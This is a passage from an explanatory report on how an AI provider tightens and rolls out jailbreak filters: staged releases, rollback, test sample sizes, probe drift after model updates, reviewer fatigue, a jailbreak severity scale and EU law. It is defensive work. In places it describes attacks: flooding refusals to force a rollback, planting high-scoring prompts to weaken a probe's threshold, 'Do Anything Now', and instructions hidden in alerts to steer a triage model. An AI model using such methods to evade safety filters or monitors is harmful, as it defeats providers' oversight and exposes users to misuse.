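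Next, the new filter scores live traffic in shadow mode, which tests it on what people are asking now while the old filter still decides what gets blocked. Live requests have no labels, so if the new filter flags a request that the old one passed, it may have caught a bypass or wrongly flagged the technician. Pal and colleagues therefore have a stronger language model judge each exchange without seeing the filter's decision, rather than counting disagreements between the filters as errors. People then decide the cases where the model and the filter disagree, and check a sample of those where they agree.

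A shadow run can't show what users do after a refusal, and it protects nobody while it lasts. It can also cause harm. CrowdStrike intended its July rule only to gather data about possible new attack techniques, but the rule crashed the computers anyway.

The provider then lets the new filter block requests for a small share of users, say 1%. The provider should select whole accounts at random, so that no account gets a refusal and then an answer to the same question. It can now see complaints, repeated attempts and failed agent runs. But 99% of attackers still face the old filter, and an attacker with several accounts can compare their responses to learn what changed.

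If refusals stay within the limit, the provider widens the release to perhaps 10% of users, then half, then all. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* that Cisco staff never overwrite a filter. Staff run each new version beside the old one and move customers across gradually, so they can move them back at once. Swanda and colleagues did not measure how many bad versions this process stopped.

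#### When to roll back

An automatic rule can restore the previous filter if refusals rise too far, but attackers could exploit a rule that counts every refusal. Someone who wants the router bypass to work again could send thousands of requests that only the new filter blocks, raising refusals until the system restores the old one. The provider can prevent most of this manipulation by counting only refused requests that a reviewer has judged harmless and capping how many count from each account, though the review slows the rollback.

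A rollback also has to restore the filter, its threshold and any extra rules together. Setting the threshold back to 80 on a retrained filter doesn't bring back the old behaviour, because the new filter scores requests differently. Staff should practise the rollback on every type of rule, since Cloudflare's emergency control failed on a type that nobody had tried it on.

If a new filter breaks completely, the system needs a default response. Cloudflare planned to have its systems return to a known good state or let traffic through unchecked. Letting traffic through may suit a website's firewall, but a filter against biological weapons should return to its previous version.

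The times in this table are estimates for a service with ten million requests a day.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Large errors on known subjects | New subjects, customers without stored data | Minutes to hours |
| Shadow mode | Errors on current traffic, slow performance | Users' reactions to a refusal | About a day, to cover busy and quiet hours |
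| 1% of users | Complaints, retries, failed agent runs | Small increases, problems in small groups | About half a day |
| Wider release | Rarer problems | Harm that appears only after weeks | One or two days |
| Rollback | Limits the damage from a bad version | Refusals that have already happened | Minutes, once somebody or something notices |

### How many requests does a test need?

Refusals vary by chance, so a test has to be large enough to tell a real increase from luck. Suppose the old filter refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, as Anthropic's did in its shadow test, and the provider wants to know whether the new one refuses 0.10%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing if the rate has doubled (the power). The number of harmless requests needed in each group is approximately

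n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.0005 and p₂ = 0.001, the first factor is 7.84, the bracket is about 0.0015 and the denominator is 0.00000025. That gives about 47,000 requests in each group.

The provider would expect about 24 refusals under the old filter and 47 under the new one. Reviewers can read all 71 to check that the requests were harmless. If the 1% of users who get the new filter send 100,000 requests a day, the test takes about 11 hours. Smaller increases in refusals take much longer to detect.

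| Refusal rate under the new filter | Harmless requests in each group | Time with 1% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 863,000 | Nearly 9 days |
| 0.10% | 47,000 | 11 hours |
| 0.50% | Roughly 2,100 | Half an hour |

An increase in the rate of wrong refusals to 0.06% would mean another 1,000 every day, and a test lasting half a day would probably miss it, so the provider has to keep measuring the rate after the release is complete.

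Shadow mode needs fewer requests because both filters score the same ones. If the new filter refuses everything the old one did plus an equal number of other requests, about 16,000 requests are enough. But the formula assumes refusals are independent. If each affected user gets five refusals in a row, the provider needs about five times as many requests, or 235,000 in each group. Checking the result every hour and stopping at the first alarm also raises the false alarm rate above 5%, so each check needs a stricter limit.

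#### Tests for small groups

Suppose 2% of requests concern security, and the new filter raises the refusal rate for harmless security requests from 0.05% to 1% but leaves the rate for other requests at 0.05%. The overall rate rises only to 0.069%. A test with 47,000 requests in each group would miss that increase almost four times out of five, even though security staff would have harmless requests refused 20 times as often.

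A separate test on the security requests would probably catch it. Each group contains about 940 of them, and the provider would see about nine refusals under the new filter and one or none under the old one.

Some groups send too few requests for a limited release to test the filter's effect on them. If vaccine researchers send 1,000 requests a day, a release to 1% of users covers about ten. The provider then needs to test the filter on stored requests that specialists have labelled. If the new filter refuses none of 3,000 representative harmless requests, the provider can be about 95% confident that the true refusal rate for such requests is below 0.1%.

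Testing many groups raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one alarm is 64% even if nothing has changed. The provider can set a stricter level for each group, which requires more requests, or respond to a first alarm by testing that group again.

### When the underlying model changes

A filter's error rate can also change even if nobody changes the filter. A probe reads numbers inside the main model, so an update to that model changes what the probe reads. Shire and Kim (2026) measured the effect in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, using public models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold.

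In 10 of 18 comparisons, the probe flagged harmless prompts at least twice as often. The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless prompts, came when the instruction-trained version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version. In one comparison, between two releases of Mistral's instruction-following model, the probe became too permissive, and the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

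These changes barely affected a common measure of filter quality, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one. It never changed by more than 0.6 percentage points. The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so if every score rises by ten points, it stays the same even though more harmless prompts cross a fixed threshold.

The 10-in-18 figure probably overstates the risk for a provider that updates a finished chatbot. Eight of the ten came from a first set of nine comparisons, most of which compared a basic model with a version trained to follow instructions. In the second set, mostly updates to models that already followed instructions, three of nine thresholds failed, and in two of those cases the prompt format had also changed.

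Repairing the threshold after a model update takes little computation. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and moved the threshold until the probe flagged 1% of them again. In the nine comparisons of the first set, this brought the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target. It didn't always restore the detection rate. In the Mistral case with the largest increase, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts after the repair, compared with 39.6% before the update.

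Attackers must also be unable to add to the stored prompts. With 1,000 stored prompts and a target of flagging 1% of them, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score. If an attacker adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores, the threshold rises above the score of every harmless prompt, and the probe then catches less than 2% of harmful prompts.

Overall checks can also miss a drop in detection of a single category of harm. The researchers built updates to weaken detection of one category. For one of the three categories, three of five attempts cut detection by at least ten percentage points without triggering either overall check. A test with 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category caught all three of these updates, but the researchers designed it after seeing the attack's results.

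#### Keeping scores comparable

Retraining a filter creates a similar problem, because a score of 80 may no longer mean what it did before. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) proposes converting the scores to a fixed scale at each release. Software runs harmless examples through the new filter and measures how often they reach each score. On the fixed scale, one harmless request in 100 scores 0.3 or higher, one in 1,000 scores 0.5 or higher, and one in 10,000 scores 0.7 or higher. A rule such as "block above 0.5" can then stay the same after retraining.

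Berlin tested the method on credit card fraud, not on AI filters. After fitting the scale to 59,706 legitimate transactions, Berlin checked it on 139,315 others. For targets from 10% down to 0.1%, false positive rates were within 2.3% of the target. At 0.01%, the rate was 7.2% off, but that result depends on only 13 transactions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.005% and 0.016%. The test also used a single detector, so it supports the scale's accuracy on similar data but not its stability over a series of releases.

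Berlin recommends about 4/(r²p) harmless examples to measure a false positive rate p with a relative error of r. A provider would need about 128,000 examples to measure a 0.05% rate with a relative error of 25%, so Shire and Kim's 1,000 prompts would be far too few to measure such a low rate that precisely.

### Testing during an attack

The steps take about three days in total on the estimates above, and Swanda and colleagues allow several days to weeks for a new filter model. In the earlier example with 20 harmful uses a day, each day of testing would let through about 19 that the retrained filter would have stopped, or about 56 over three days.

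A temporary lower threshold reduces this to about one a day, but it blocks far more harmless questions than the retrained filter does. The delay therefore mainly affects legitimate users, and testing for longer than necessary causes more over-blocking.

Cisco uses a faster route for urgent threats. Staff write a signature, a text pattern that matches the attack, because its effect is easier to predict than a retrained model's. Software scans all stored prompts with the signature, and staff inspect what changed. Cisco then releases the signature gradually, with a shadow run only if staff want further checks. CrowdStrike's failed update also consisted of pattern rules, so predictability is a poor reason to skip releasing to a small group first.

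Even a 15-minute trial of the rule on 1% of users would help. At 20 harmful uses a day, the delay would allow about 0.2 more on average. The trial group would send about 1,000 requests in that time. If the rule wrongly refused 2% of them, the provider would see about 20 refusals where it expected one or none. The trial couldn't detect a doubling of the wrong refusal rate from 0.05% to 0.1%, so an emergency rule needs other limits after its release.

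### Keeping emergency rules temporary

The case for an emergency rule weakens as attackers abandon the bypass. At first, the lower threshold stops about 18 harmful uses a day. If missing a harmful use is 99 times as bad as wrongly blocking a request, the rule is worthwhile as long as it wrongly blocks fewer than about 1,800 requests a day. When it stops only one harmful use a day, that limit falls to 99. The rule still wrongly blocks the same number of requests, because technicians keep asking about their routers.

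An expiry date makes the provider reconsider the rule. The rule might lapse after 72 hours unless someone renews it with evidence from the past day. The provider should get a warning well before the deadline, because the gap reopens if the rule lapses before the retrained filter is ready. People can also start renewing the rule out of habit, so after two renewals the provider could require it to go through the full release procedure or end.

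A ceiling on added refusals has to cover all emergency rules together. Ten rules that each add only 0.02 percentage points would together raise a 0.05% refusal rate to 0.25%. Groups such as security staff need their own ceiling for the same reason they need their own tests. When the total reaches the ceiling, staff have to narrow or remove a rule before adding another. As with rollback, the provider should count only refusals of harmless requests, or an attacker could use up the ceiling by sending harmful ones.

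A narrow scope makes both limits easier to meet. A rule for requests that resemble the router bypass affects fewer people than a lower threshold for all cybersecurity requests. Scope also includes the number of products a rule reaches. Pal and colleagues describe a central list of attack patterns at Uber, where a single addition protects every agent. A mistake in that list could also affect every agent.

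The provider also needs to record what changed in each version, when and why it changed, which examples the change was based on, and the test results. Uber logs the rule version with every decision its filter makes. With such a log, support staff could have told the Hacker News customer whether a filter had sent his requests to an older model. Swanda and colleagues give every signature release its own identifier and keep several earlier versions ready to restore.

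Finally, the record should name an owner for each rule, who receives the expiry warning and the refusal counts and must renew, narrow or remove the rule. It should also name a deputy in case the owner is away at the deadline.

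## Which decisions should a person make?

A provider can name an owner for each of a few dozen emergency rules, but not for every block and account check on a service with ten million requests a day. In choosing which decisions a person should make, it should consider how much harm a delay could cause, how many people a mistake would affect, and how easily it could undo the decision.

| Decision | Cost of waiting | People a mistake affects | Ease of reversal | What a person should do |
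|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block one request | High, since the user is waiting for an answer | One user | Nothing to undo | Check a sample afterwards |
| Hold an account temporarily | High during an attack | One user, or a whole organisation | Easy if the hold expires | Check before extending it |
| Ban an account permanently | Low once a hold is in place | One user, or a whole organisation | Hard | Approve it first |
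| Tighten a filter for everyone | Moderate | Every user of the filter | Easy, though lost answers stay lost | Approve it first, or be ready to stop it |
| Withdraw a model | Depends on the attack | Every user | Technically easy, but expensive | Approve it first, at a senior level |
| Report a user to the authorities | Low unless somebody is in danger | One person, perhaps severely | Impossible | Approve it first |
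| Loosen a control | More wrong blocks in the meantime | Possible victims of misuse | The control can return, but the harm remains | Approve new permissions, let mild checks lapse |

A temporary hold gives a provider time to decide on a permanent ban. Once the forty accounts that used the router bypass are on hold, they can do no further damage, so a reviewer can take two days over each one. Without a hold, the provider has to either rush the ban or leave the account open during the review.

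The reviewer can also ask for information that the filter never receives, such as a penetration tester's contract with her client. Anthropic lists penetration testing and exploit development among the activities it currently blocks on Fable 5, although security professionals do both every day. It says legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

Reports to authorities need different handling depending on whether they name a user. A report that describes a bypass technique without naming anyone can go out within hours, and a mistake in it leads to little more than some wasted testing. A report that names a user can lead to a police investigation, which a later correction may not end. If the conversation suggests that somebody is in immediate danger, the provider needs a person on call who can decide within minutes whether to report it.

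Loosening controls is the hardest decision in the table to settle with the three tests, because delay and error harm different people. Mild account checks can lapse without anyone's approval, as OpenAI's do. Restoring an old threshold can also be automatic once the retrained filter has passed its tests. But permitting a new kind of use changes what the provider considers acceptable, and tests on stored requests can't determine whether it should be. Anthropic made such a change when it let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities.

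### Approving, stopping and reviewing

A person can approve a change before it takes effect, stop it while it is running, or review it afterwards. Companies often call all of these human oversight, although they protect users very differently. CrowdStrike's staff stopped a faulty rule after 78 minutes, but by then more than 8 million computers had crashed. Review afterwards comes even later, but it suits individual blocks because each mistake is small and the reviewer can use it to improve the filter.

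The choice between approving first and stopping later is closest for a service-wide threshold. Suppose 100,000 of the ten million daily requests are harmless questions about networks. In the earlier invented test, lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 raised the number of wrongly blocked questions from 20 to 400 in every 10,000, which here means 3,800 more a day. At first it also stops about 18 harmful uses a day. Tightening before anyone has approved it is therefore better if

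cost of a missed harmful use / cost of a wrong block > 3,800 / 18 ≈ 211.

The length of the wait determines how much the provider loses by choosing wrongly, although it doesn't appear in this formula because both kinds of harm grow at a constant rate. If an engineer on call can answer in half an hour, the provider risks either about 79 wrong blocks or 0.4 harmful uses. If nobody looks until Monday morning, 60 hours later, it risks either 9,500 wrong blocks or 45 harmful uses. Most providers are probably unsure about the ratio, and a provider in that position gains more from a well-staffed on-call rota than from a better estimate.

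Someone also has to decide in advance what happens if the engineer doesn't answer. A narrow block on inputs that closely match a confirmed bypass can take effect anyway and expire after a few hours. The provider shouldn't withdraw a model by default, so it needs an executive whom staff can reach at night to make that decision. There may be little time, as in June, when US officials by one account gave Anthropic 90 minutes.

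### What an alert must contain

An alert is useful if its reader can make a decision from it. Suppose the engineer on call for the router bypass receives the message "High-risk activity detected, score 91. Restrict accounts?" She can't tell whether the model produced working code, whether the accounts are connected, or what the system has already done. She has to look up this information or follow the suggestion without it.

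A better alert would show her the request, the answer, and whether the answer reached the user. It would show that forty accounts sent nearly identical requests overnight and that many of them had never asked about routers before. It would include how weaker models performed on the same task without the bypass. She also needs to know which version of the filter was running, which emergency measures are in place and when they expire, exactly what she is being asked to approve, and what will happen if she doesn't respond.

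Research on security operations centres, where analysts watch a company's network for intrusions, supports the emphasis on context. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. Participants complained about large numbers of false alarms, but many of the alarms they called false were technically correct. The detector had found the behaviour it was designed to detect, but that behaviour had a legitimate explanation inside the organisation. A more accurate detector wouldn't remove such alarms. Analysts can dismiss them quickly only if the alert includes enough information about the organisation to show the explanation.

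Likewise, a filter that flags the penetration tester's request for exploit code has identified the request correctly, but her contract makes it legitimate. The alert should therefore show whether the provider has verified her identity and how she normally uses her account.

### Ten thousand alerts a day

The earlier base-rate example produced roughly 10,000 alerts a day, of which about 100 were real. If reviewers spend five minutes on each alert, a day's alerts take about 833 hours, which is more than eight hours for each real one. That workload fills 104 eight-hour shifts. Alerts also arrive at weekends, so a provider whose staff work five days a week would need about 146 reviewers, before allowing for holidays and illness.

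A large company could afford this, but it would be a poor use of 146 skilled people. If the second detector in the same example made mistakes independently of the filter, it would leave about 195 alerts, which reviewers could read in two shifts. If 1,000 false alerts remained after the second check, the work would take between 11 and 12 shifts.

The second detector also dismisses about four real alerts a day, among roughly 9,800 dismissals. A reviewer who spends a whole shift each day checking about 100 randomly chosen dismissals will find a real alert only once every 25 days or so. Sampling is still a worthwhile check on the detector. If an update made it dismiss half of all real alerts, or about 50 a day, the same reviewer would find one roughly every two days.

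Grouping similar alerts often saves more time than filtering them. A reviewer who sees the forty router requests as one case makes one decision about the technique and then checks the accounts for exceptions.

### Tired and trusting reviewers

Reviewers who receive too many alerts start to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) measured it in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians whose software reminded them about tests and treatments. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, and by 10% with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats.

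The researchers found no effect of general workload, and no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to a newly introduced reminder. This suggests that repeated, uninformative reminders do more damage than a heavy workload. The study was observational, and clinicians may have been right to reject many reminders, so the decline isn't a direct measure of missed harm. For an AI provider, the findings are a reason to combine repeated alerts about the same account before hiring more people to read them.

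Automation bias is the opposite failure, in which a person relies on a machine's suggestion and overlooks evidence against it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Half had an automated aid that was usually right. These students missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed the instruction 65% of the time.

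Like students in a simulator, specialists make such errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

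Both failures can happen in one review team. A reviewer who has dismissed 99 false alerts in a row is likely to dismiss the next one, and a reviewer whose screen displays "probable attack" is likely to agree. Reviewers could record their own judgement before seeing the score, since the order in which they see information probably matters. Similarly, the language model that checks Uber's filter judges each exchange without knowing the filter's decision.

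#### Help from other AI systems

Companies increasingly use a language model to read alerts first, gather the relevant records and draft a conclusion. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) studied one such tool in live operations at companies and found that adoption was associated with a 30% reduction in the average time to resolve a security incident. At five minutes per alert, a similar saving would cut the 104 shifts to 73.

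The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells such a tool, and they acknowledge that they couldn't rule out other causes. Companies that adopted the tool may have been improving their operations anyway. The study also measured speed, and analysts can work quickly by accepting every suggestion. Given the experiments on automation bias, it's important to know how often analysts corrected the tool when it was wrong, which resolution times don't measure.

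At an AI provider, the model that reads an alert also reads text written by the attacker, which may include instructions meant to influence the model. Letting the model order the queue is relatively safe, because a mistake only delays a case that somebody will still see. Letting it close cases is riskier, and a provider that allows this should limit it to groups of alerts where people have checked many earlier decisions.

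### A shared scale for severity

Reviewers also need to agree on how serious a confirmed bypass is. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, published in July 2026, adds a bypass's scores on four axes to get an initial level from CJS-0 to CJS-4.

| Axis | What lowers the score | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools already give the same help | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
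| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public or very easy to find |

The capability gain axis depends on knowledge of cybersecurity, while the ease of weaponisation axis depends on skill at using language models. A bypass might require great ingenuity to carry out, yet produce code that no human expert could write quickly. Unreliable output reduces the capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the answers that work.

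Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. Anthropic gives a rating of CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to a bypass that only produces a harmless textbook example of a database attack.

A bypass can be very general without being severe. The think tank CNAS (2026) gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a text that early ChatGPT users could add to almost any forbidden request to get an answer. It would score highly on breadth and discoverability. But if a skilled attacker could get nothing useful from the early model, the bypass's capability gain would be zero. Under Anthropic's rules, scoring stops when that gain is zero.

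#### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If somebody had used a bypass at that time to make a model find the flaw, when no other tool could, the bypass would have been serious. Using the same bypass to get the same answer today would be CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell.

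The level therefore depends on a baseline that changes as other models improve, so a provider has to reassess old bypasses. An emergency rule justified by a high score in July may be only weakly justified in November. The score also depends on who does the comparison. By Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, the bypass that led to Fable 5's withdrawal would probably have scored zero for capability gain.

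#### The floor

Staff may raise the calculated level but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three main reasons for raising it: a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; no fix is likely soon; or the bypass becomes much worse when combined with another.

The first reason addresses a weakness in adding up scores. A hostile group's secret technique that takes great skill and works on one kind of target would score low on three axes, even if it let the group break into a power station. The rule against lowering the level prevents a company from playing down an embarrassing finding after it sees the result. But staff still choose the four scores, so a company that wanted a low level could give low scores from the start. An outside reviewer would need to see the evidence for each score to notice this.

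The scale also doesn't specify which response each level justifies. Anthropic says it will calibrate its response to severity, but it promises immediate measures only for the worst class, such as a bypass that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. A high level is a good reason to block the technique at once, but the decision to withdraw the model also depends on what its users would lose, which isn't part of the score.

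#### Adoption and criticism

In November 2026, after Anthropic's draft, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar framework for rating cybersecurity bypasses. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, the framework uses capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, which correspond closely to Anthropic's four axes. The Forum still plans to test the framework on different bypasses and is accepting comments until 21 December. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the framework to CVSS, the system security teams use to score software flaws from 0 to 10.

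Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* uses the history of CVSS to make the most detailed criticism of Anthropic's proposal. It calls the four criteria a reasonable start but argues that severity alone is a bad guide to what to fix first. CVSS scores don't record whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. A later system that predicts exploitation let organisations cover the same risk with an eighth of the work, and US federal policy has moved away from deadlines based on CVSS.

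The same bypass can also matter much more in one product than in another. A customer service chatbot may give an embarrassing answer, while an agent with access to a company's servers can take actions on them. Kumari reports similar advice from Microsoft to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone. None of the Forum's four factors covers the setting or evidence of actual use, so this criticism applies to the newer framework too.

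Resilient Cyber also objects that companies would own the scale used to judge their models. It would prefer that the scale belong to a group such as OWASP, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of that project, so he isn't neutral. But the objection is still strong, and the Forum's version does little to resolve it, since the Forum represents the same companies.

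Competing scales could also give conflicting results. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 for bypasses submitted to a reward programme. The share of tested vendors affected makes up 25% of the score, and the share of tested models makes up 15%. A bypass that works on every tested model therefore gets at least 4 points, however little it unlocks. The same bypass could get no points under Anthropic's draft. The two scores serve different purposes, but a newspaper that quoted one without explanation could easily mislead its readers.

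Governments might not use either one. According to Semafor's *View*, the White House discussed a framework for evaluating the cybersecurity risks of advanced models with OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't plan to publish the details. The columnist defends withholding them partly because the knowledge could be strategically valuable, but without the details, a provider can't tell which level on its own scale would lead officials to demand a model's withdrawal.

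### Is human review real?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) makes the best-known case against relying on human review. Green examined 41 policies that required some form of human oversight when public bodies used algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. They tend to defer to bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

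Green also argues that such policies cause harm of their own. Requiring human review makes a faulty system look acceptable, so an organisation may adopt one that it would otherwise have rejected. When the system fails, the blame falls on a front-line employee who had little chance of correcting it. An AI provider could also use human review to make a faulty system look acceptable. If its reviewers spend 40 seconds on each ban that software proposes and confirm 99% of them, the provider can claim that a person approved every ban, even though the reviews helped hardly anyone.

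Human review can also be too slow. An AI agent may finish an attack within hours, and an attacker can flood the review queue to lengthen the delay. Review is too slow for single requests, so people shouldn't be the ones approving them.

Green's criticism is less persuasive for the other decisions. A temporary hold stops the attack while the reviewer works, and waiting half an hour before a service-wide change does little harm. Green's evidence is also mainly about predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and officials don't quickly learn whether those predictions were right. An engineer can confirm a bypass by running it and looking at the result, so she learns from each case, and a colleague can check her work. Decisions about a user's intentions are more like Green's cases, and his criticism is strongest there.

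Removing the person doesn't solve the problem either, because the software would still make mistakes and nobody could catch them. Green proposes that an organisation should have to justify using the algorithm at all, then show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would be able to review both.

A provider can produce some of that evidence with little effort by testing its reviewers. Suppose that each month it adds 100 cases to the review queue where it knows the proposed ban is wrong, without telling reviewers which ones they are. If they reject 85 of the bans, the review is correcting errors. If they reject only 15, the provider should stop describing the bans as human decisions, and either give reviewers more time and information or replace permanent bans with temporary ones. The test needs realistic cases, since reviewers will soon recognise obvious fakes.

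### Appeals by blocked users

An appeal lets the affected user, who has the strongest reason to correct a mistake, give a reviewer information that the alert lacked. The technician can explain that she manages the routers in her own office. But she can appeal only if she knows that a safeguard acted on her request, and Fable 5's hidden safeguard kept users from knowing this.

The provider also has to be able to act on the result of an appeal. OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual end user's identifier, so a user could win an appeal against a block and remain blocked.

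Appeals are a poor measure of how often a provider makes mistakes. Suppose it places 1,000 accounts on hold in a month, 200 of them by mistake. Fifty of the wrongly held users appeal, along with 20 attackers. Reviewers lift the hold for 40 of the 50 and reject all the attackers. They have granted 57% of appeals, although only 20% of holds were mistaken, and they have found just 40 of the 200 mistakes. Another ten wrongly held users appealed and lost, and 150 never appealed, perhaps because they gave up, didn't understand the notice or opened an account elsewhere.

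To find the true rate, the provider has to review a random sample of holds that nobody appealed. It has time for this because appeals take little time compared with alerts, about 23 hours a month for 70 appeals at 20 minutes each. A second reviewer should handle the appeals without seeing the original conclusion, or the appeal may repeat the same automation bias. The reviewer also needs the authority to lift the hold and correct the rule behind it, so that other users don't run into the same mistake.

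Attackers will also appeal, to regain access and to learn why they were caught. The provider can ask for evidence that is hard to fake, such as a client's confirmation of a penetration test, without revealing scores or trigger words.

### What European law requires

No provision of EU law deals specifically with tightening controls after a bypass, but several affect parts of the response. They apply to different companies, and some cover much less than their wording might suggest.

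Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to clarify when companies may use automated decisions for contracts.

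Permanently losing an account that somebody needs for their job might be significant enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, but one refused question about routers is very unlikely to be. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided a comparable case in April 2023, when drivers challenged Uber's decisions to deactivate their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found their role was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. A provider therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "confirm". The article protects only individuals, so a company that loses its account can't rely on it.

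Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provision most often associated with human oversight, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. It specifically mentions automation bias. But the high-risk category covers listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products, so it normally doesn't include a filter on a general chatbot. Legislators have also postponed these duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products.

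Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The law presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must test their models against attacks, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

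Under the Act, a successful bypass is a serious incident only if it leads to serious harm, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, sets deadlines for a first report. After learning that its model was involved, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious harm. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with Article 55. These deadlines leave enough time for a person to check a report before it goes out.

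The EU's strictest rule on appeals is Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms other than small companies. When a platform removes a user's content or suspends their account for illegal content or a breach of its rules, it must let them complain free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are handled, and the platform may not decide them by automated means alone. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, so a chatbot that answers one person in private usually isn't covered. A service on which users publish their generated images or conversations may be.
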